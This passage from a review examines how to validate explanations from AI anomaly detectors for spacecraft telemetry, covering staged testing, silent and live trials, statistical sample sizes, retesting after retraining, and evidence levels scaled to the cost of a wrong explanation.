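| Simple simulation | Textbook equations of motion | Thousands of tests |
| Detailed simulation | A realistic model of the spacecraft | Tests in Basilisk; number not given |
| Processor in the loop | The spacecraft's processor | Ten tests |
| Hardware in the loop | Real control electronics, sensors or actuators | Eight tests |
| Robotic emulation | Physical motion and real sensor noise | Skipped, because the network did not process sensor images |
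| Orbit | The whole satellite in space | A flight test |

The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands. They also showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. Finding such problems on the ground is a strong argument for testing in stages.

Hobbs and colleagues say that a system should meet defined criteria before it moves to the next stage, but they publish no thresholds, so readers cannot tell what result would have prevented the network from flying. Results from the ground tests closely matched those from the flight, which is good evidence that the simulations were realistic. However, the team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, so the simulated results were not a forecast.

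At every stage, Hobbs and colleagues insist on closed-loop tests, in which each decision changes what the system sees next. Replaying recorded data cannot show how an early mistake leads to later ones. This also applies to explanations, which affect the system through the person who acts on them. If an explanation persuades an engineer to switch off a heater, the next readings will be colder, and the engineer may mistake this for a new fault. A mission simulator can reproduce that temperature drop, but archived telemetry cannot.

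Two protections continue to work in flight. Guardrails block or change unsafe commands, and a "watchdog" warns if the network is likely to perform badly. The watchdog is a statistical model that predicts performance from the network's internal activations. In a test on flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That much warning could be very useful, although this is only one event.

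In this event, the satellite missed its pointing requirement because the network was correctly turning the sensor away from the Sun. An operator who saw only the warning, a falling prediction, might have assumed that the network was failing and taken control at the wrong moment. A short explanation that the satellite was avoiding the Sun could have prevented this, but the framework does not test such explanations.

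Hobbs and colleagues recommend tests with operators to measure workload and situation awareness and to try out ways of handing control between people and the software. They argue that trust should match how well the system performs, and that early tests with people lead to systems operators will use. But the stages in the table don't include these tests, so a system could go through every stage without an operator having tried to understand it. The case study reports no such tests either. The paper concentrates on onboard decisions and leaves verification of how autonomous systems collaborate with people to future work.

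### Human readiness levels and aviation guidance

Human readiness levels cover the users that TRLs leave out. The American standard ANSI/HFES 400, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, defines nine levels for teams to use alongside TRLs. At the middle levels, people try prototypes in simulations of parts of the job. Higher levels require tests with representative users under operational conditions. At the top level, the system is in successful use and the organisation systematically monitors how well people and technology perform together.

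A detector could have a high technology readiness level (TRL) after years of reliable service, while its explanation display had a low human readiness level because it had never been tested with an engineer. Even a high human readiness level would not prove that the explanations help, because the scale does not require comparing the same tool with and without them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses explanations more directly. It published guidance for level 1 machine learning applications in 2021 and extended it to level 2 in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work together with one, and level 3 systems have more autonomy. A tool that flags an anomaly and leaves the diagnosis to an engineer would fit level 1.

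The handbook took its distinction between two kinds of explanation from EASA, which bases it on who needs the information. A developer or certification specialist needs to understand the model, while a user needs to understand how the system reached a particular result. EASA also considers whether the user gets this information at the right time and in the right amount of detail. A full SHAP ranking might suit an engineer who investigates a flag the next morning but take too long for the flight controller on duty to read. EASA's guidance is for aviation, so a space mission would have to choose to adopt it.

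## The evidence a review should ask for

Neither the readiness scales nor ECSS's handbook sets a minimum standard of evidence for explanations. The requirements proposed here are a judgement based on the gaps in existing tests, except where a named source supports them. They suit literature reviews, which must decide whether a published method deserves the label "operational", and mission reviews, which must decide whether a particular team may use it.

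A literature review can only rely on what developers have published. If they don't mention a test, the reviewer should write "not reported" rather than guess the result. A mission review can ask for logs, order new tests and attach conditions, but its approval should cover only one team and one use. Both should rate the explanation separately from the detector. For DLR's ATHMoS, a literature review could record that the detector is in routine use, but that nobody has reported a benefit from its explanation, a table of contributing statistics.

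### What each claim requires

The table lists four claims a supplier might make, the minimum evidence that would support each one, and findings that should lead a reviewer to reject the claim.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Works on a benchmark | A named dataset and model version; a score for faithfulness or fault correctness, with all settings; scores for a random ranking and for competing methods | The score is no better than chance; developers tuned the method on the test cases; a supposedly faithful explanation stays the same when the model changes |
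| Identifies real faults | Causes that engineers confirmed without the tool; data cut off at the alarm; acceptable answers written down beforehand; results for every eligible fault, with a confidence limit | The method needs data from after the alarm; it names the same part for look-alike events; the supplier left out failures |
| Helps operators | Named users making a named decision; the same alarms with and without explanations; cases where the model is wrong; scored decisions | People do no better than with the alarm alone; uninformative text works as well; extra acceptance of wrong diagnoses cancels the gain |
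| Operationally mature | Evidence for everything the explanation claims in service, including decision benefit; a prospective trial on live telemetry with fixed versions; a log of misses; retests after retraining | Live results fall well below archive results; the model or display changes without a retest; nobody records misses; staff no longer read the explanations |

The tests for maturity depend on what the explanation is meant to show. EUMETSAT's scatter plots only show how an orbit differs from the training data, so they need a faithfulness test but don't have to identify a cause. If a later version added the label "probable cause: cooler", the team would also have to test that label against confirmed faults.

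### Setting the terms of a trial

The claim that an explanation method "helps engineers understand anomalies" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that it "helps the on-call thermal engineer decide by noon whether to open an anomaly report". *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of cancer models, recommends specifying the intended user and decision in advance.

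The team should then freeze the version of everything that can alter the explanation, so that it is clear which product the trial tested. This includes the detector, its alarm threshold, the explanation method, its replacement values, the display, and any language model that writes the text, along with its instructions.

Reviewing a fixed model is difficult when a detector retrains itself. ATHMoS updates nightly and weekly, producing more than 400 models a year. Stopping the updates would mean testing a different system from the one in use. It would be better to keep the retraining procedure constant and save every model with its explanations, so that engineers can reproduce any of them later.

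### Live data first, then live decisions

A prospective trial runs on data that did not exist when the developers finished the model. Hospitals often begin with a "silent" trial, in which the model runs on new patients but clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. The model's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery above one that doesn't. This was 0.90 on the original data but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. At its decision threshold, the model flagged every new patient's kidney.

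The main cause was that the original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before analysing them, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and a retrained version of the model scored 0.91 on a second group of new patients. A telemetry detector could fail in the same way if a ground software update changed how the system rounds or samples a reading. Testing on archived data would not reveal this if all the data came from before the update.

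A silent trial cannot show whether explanations help, because nobody reads them. *TRIAGE*, on diagnostic AI, explains that silent evaluation can detect drift in the data without influencing care, but only a trial in which clinicians see the output can measure how it changes their decisions. A spacecraft trial could therefore have a hidden phase followed by a visible one. In the visible phase, the software would show the explanation for a random half of the alarms, and engineers would record a diagnosis for every alarm while the existing process continued.

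The visible phase is a live version of the comparison between an alert alone and an alert with an explanation. A simulator is better for the full four-condition design and for testing wrong diagnoses. If the tool is wrong one time in ten, 40 live alarms will include only about four mistakes, split between the two halves, whereas a simulator can present as many as the experimenters want. But *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) points out that people may be more cautious with real decisions than with hypothetical ones, so simulator results still need checking in live operation.

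### Recording what the tool missed

Schlag and colleagues describe a system at the French space agency CNES whose users investigate days with high anomaly scores and track them in a history database. A review can use such a record to count false alarms but not missed faults, because a fault that never raised the score would not appear in it.

The team needs a list of faults that doesn't come from the detector. For the debris search, Trollope and colleagues compared the results with impacts staff had identified in annual reviews of satellite performance. At DLR, engineers can report missed anomalies on the ATHMoS feedback wiki, according to Helmsauer and colleagues. A mission could also check every anomaly report against the detector's output and record separately whether the detector raised an alarm and whether the explanation pointed to the cause.

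Inspecting a random sample of unflagged data also helps, but a small sample can miss many anomalies. In DLR's study of ground station contacts, the engineer accepted only eight of the flagged contacts as true anomalies, and nobody inspected the 1,415 contacts that the detectors had not flagged. If the engineer had checked 100 of those at random and found nothing wrong, the rest could still have contained about 40 anomalies (at 95 per cent confidence).

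### How many faults are enough

For five successes in five, as in the debris search, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit on the success rate follows from

$$p_{\min}^{5}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\min}=0.05^{1/5}\approx 0.55$$

So a perfect record on five faults is compatible with a method that is wrong 45 per cent of the time.

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose a mission wants to show that the method is right at least 90 per cent of the time, and will accept no errors in the test. It needs enough cases that a method with exactly 90 per cent correctness would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

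$$0.9^{n}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9}\approx 28.4$$

The team therefore needs 29 independent cases, or 46 if the plan allows one error and 61 if it allows two. It has to choose the plan in advance, because adding cases until the result looked good enough would give a poor method many more chances to pass.

The 29-case test is also hard for a good method to pass. A method that is right 95 per cent of the time has only a 23 per cent chance of getting all 29 right. If a method fails, the team has not shown that it is right more than 90 per cent of the time, but it may still be.

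Repeated alarms from one fault are not independent, so a test may contain far fewer independent cases than alarms. For example, the first silent trial by Kwong and colleagues included 136 observations of obstructed kidneys from only 45 patients.

Collecting 29 real faults would take nearly three and a half years at the rate of anomalies on the ESA benchmark's first mission, even if engineers confirmed the cause of every anomaly and all were independent. Combining faults from several missions would be faster, but the result would be an average across those missions, and the method might do much worse on one of them.

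### What simulated faults can add

Simulated faults can fill some of the gaps. The team knows their cause, can make them mild or severe, and can simulate different causes with similar effects, such as a stopped cooler and direct sunlight, which both warm the same instrument. It can also test faults that it hopes never to see in flight. Helmsauer and colleagues injected artificial jumps and changes of slope into counter readings to check a new way of analysing them. They tested detection, but the same data could be used to test whether an explanation correctly identifies a jump or a change of slope.

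Simulations that include real hardware are more realistic. Hobbs and colleagues note that such tests can include faulty sensors or actuators, although they had not yet tried this. They add that simulators tend to omit effects such as unmodelled motion, sensor noise and actuator limits. They consider pre-flight ground tests mainly useful for showing trends and the expected range of performance.

A thousand simulated faults cannot replace 29 real ones. If the simulator represents heat flow wrongly, all thousand cases contain the same error, and the confidence limit describes only performance in the simulator. A supplier should report simulated and real results separately. Adding 24 simulated successes to five real ones and reporting 29 out of 29 would be especially misleading.

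To judge how far to trust the simulated faults, the team could recreate each of the few real faults in the simulator and compare the two explanations. If the explanation points to the cooler with real telemetry but the heater with simulated telemetry, the simulator is missing something that matters to the method. Even a perfect match wouldn't cover faults that nobody has imagined, or show how engineers use the explanation in an ordinary week with dozens of other tasks.

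### Retesting after a change

Retraining can change an explanation without changing the alarms. Suppose retraining makes the detector with two identical thermistors rely on thermistor 2 instead of thermistor 1. It raises the same alarms, so a detection test shows no change. But the faithful attribution has changed from (4, 0) to (0, 4), and an engineer who has learned that the alarm depends on thermistor 1 will now check the wrong sensor.

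The new explanation is correct in this example, but a test that required explanations to stay the same would reject it. The team has to repeat the faithfulness test on the new model, and the fault correctness test if the explanation names causes. The team should also tell users when the reasons behind a familiar alarm have changed.

Some variation between models is normal. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) recommends training a model several times with different random seeds and data samples to see how much the importance of each input varies. A flight control team could compare the changes after an update with this normal variation. If retraining usually changes the top-ranked channel in two of 40 test cases but an update changes it in 12 (invented figures), someone should investigate before the update goes into service.

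Much of this can run automatically. DLR already has a pipeline that tests ATHMoS configurations on real and synthetic telemetry and produces a report. It also plans to run an updated copy beside the operational one and keep the old version as a backup. These checks compare detections, and extending them to compare explanations would probably take little extra work.

The test cases also need maintenance. From 2017 until partway through 2019, EUMETSAT's debris check flagged two parameters almost constantly for a known reason that no longer applies. Trollope and colleagues left that behaviour out of the training data because a detector that had learned it as normal would miss it if it returned. A retest should include past behaviour of this kind, along with cases the developers have never seen, so that they cannot gradually tune the tool to the test.

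Repeating the operator trial after every nightly update would be impossible. It seems reasonable to require a new trial only after a change to the display, the explanation method, the language model or the decision, or if automatic test results fall outside the range the original trial covered.

### More evidence where mistakes cost more

Suppose a method has explained five out of five faults correctly. It could still be wrong up to 45 per cent of the time. If a wrong explanation in a weekly report wastes an hour of an engineer's time, the expected loss is at most 27 minutes per explanation. If a wrong explanation leads the team to switch off a healthy instrument for ten days, the expected loss is up to four and a half days of observations. The same evidence may therefore be enough for using the method in the report but not for switching off an instrument.

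The levels below are a proposal. Each of the three uses that involve a person also needs the evidence listed for less critical uses.

| Use | Possible harm from a wrong explanation | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly report | A wasted afternoon, or a real fault that an engineer dismisses | A faithfulness test on the mission's own detector; a check that engineers read the display correctly; a log of misses |
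| Advice to a controller on shift | The wrong procedure, or a delay in calling a specialist | A trial with controllers under realistic time limits, including false alarms and wrong diagnoses |
| Recovery command that a person approves | Lost observations or damage | At least 29 independent cases without an error, or an equivalent plan; simulator tests in which each command changes the next readings; proof that approvers catch wrong recommendations |
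| Automatic command | The explanation arrives too late to prevent harm | Tests of the command itself and independent safeguards; a faithful record for later investigation |

EUMETSAT's decision to keep outlier detection out of the control room supports a large step between the first two levels.

When an AI issues commands automatically, more evidence about its explanations cannot make up for weak evidence about its actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe safeguards that hand control to a simpler, rule-based controller when the AI's behaviour becomes unacceptable. They also warn that if AI systems eventually learn on board, engineers will have less opportunity to test them before use, and safety will depend heavily on such safeguards.

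### Checklists to borrow

Published checklists in medicine cover many of these items. DECIDE-AI is for the first live trials of AI that supports clinical decisions. Its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, include descriptions of the intended users, current practice and how the tool will fit into it. Two related guidelines are SPIRIT-AI, which covers the trial's plan, and CONSORT-AI, which covers its final report. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, CONSORT-AI includes the skills users need, how they interact with the AI and an analysis of errors. The same review advises against waiting until a model has proved accurate before studying how clinicians override it or act on its advice.

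CLIX-M, the checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, is specifically about explanations. Its 14 items include their purpose, correctness, consistency and limitations, and whether they can capture causes. It also has developers compare the most influential inputs for correct and incorrect predictions, which would suit a detector with many false alarms. But none of the items requires comparing decisions made with and without explanations. Several rely on experts' ratings, such as how well an explanation agrees with human reasoning. A faithful explanation of a bad model ought to score poorly on that rating. Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional, and *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that it still needs prospective validation in clinics.

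*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends that reports of user studies state the number of participants in each group, how the researchers recruited them, exactly what each group saw and which statistical test they used. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is not limited to medicine, requires documented tests of whether users can understand the explanations. If developers run a study for this purpose, they must report how many people took part and their qualifications. Reporting these details would have filled a gap in the published account of ESA's explanation service. However, a test of understanding doesn't measure whether the explanations improve users' decisions.

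Literature reviewers can use a checklist to see what a field leaves out. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* counted how many of the AI-specific DECIDE-AI items each study addressed, as a sign of readiness for use. Only six of 5,987 search results were eligible. A total can be misleading, though, because a study could address nearly every item and still show no benefit. *Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer* likewise argues that a completed checklist cannot replace external validation or evidence that a tool is useful.

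### The cost of waiting

The main objection to these requirements is that they would delay useful tools. A small team may never collect 29 confirmed faults, and an engineer who could use a plot today would have to wait three years for a trial to end. Hobbs and colleagues' "trust gap" is a version of this problem, since there are few chances to show that a system works if nobody trusts it.

Shadow operation addresses much of the objection because the tool can run while the evidence accumulates. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hospital governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation because the AI's output was hidden from radiologists. The results then helped the hospital choose settings and prepare its safety documents. A mission could similarly approve a hidden trial with little risk if the software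 cannot send commands or slow existing systems.

However, shadow operation requires people to maintain the tool and review its output, and few real faults may occur while it runs. The method also isn't standardized. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review which found that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them differently and have no formal guidance on how to run them. A supplier who reports a "successful shadow trial" should therefore explain who saw the output, how long the trial lasted and what result would have counted as failure.

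The objection is a good reason not to demand full evidence of maturity before every use. A team could start with a weekly report limited to modest claims, such as "these statistics differ from the training data", and apply for a more critical use once the evidence in the log supports it. Approval for the initial use should have an end date, because a team that can use the tool indefinitely has little reason to finish the trial.
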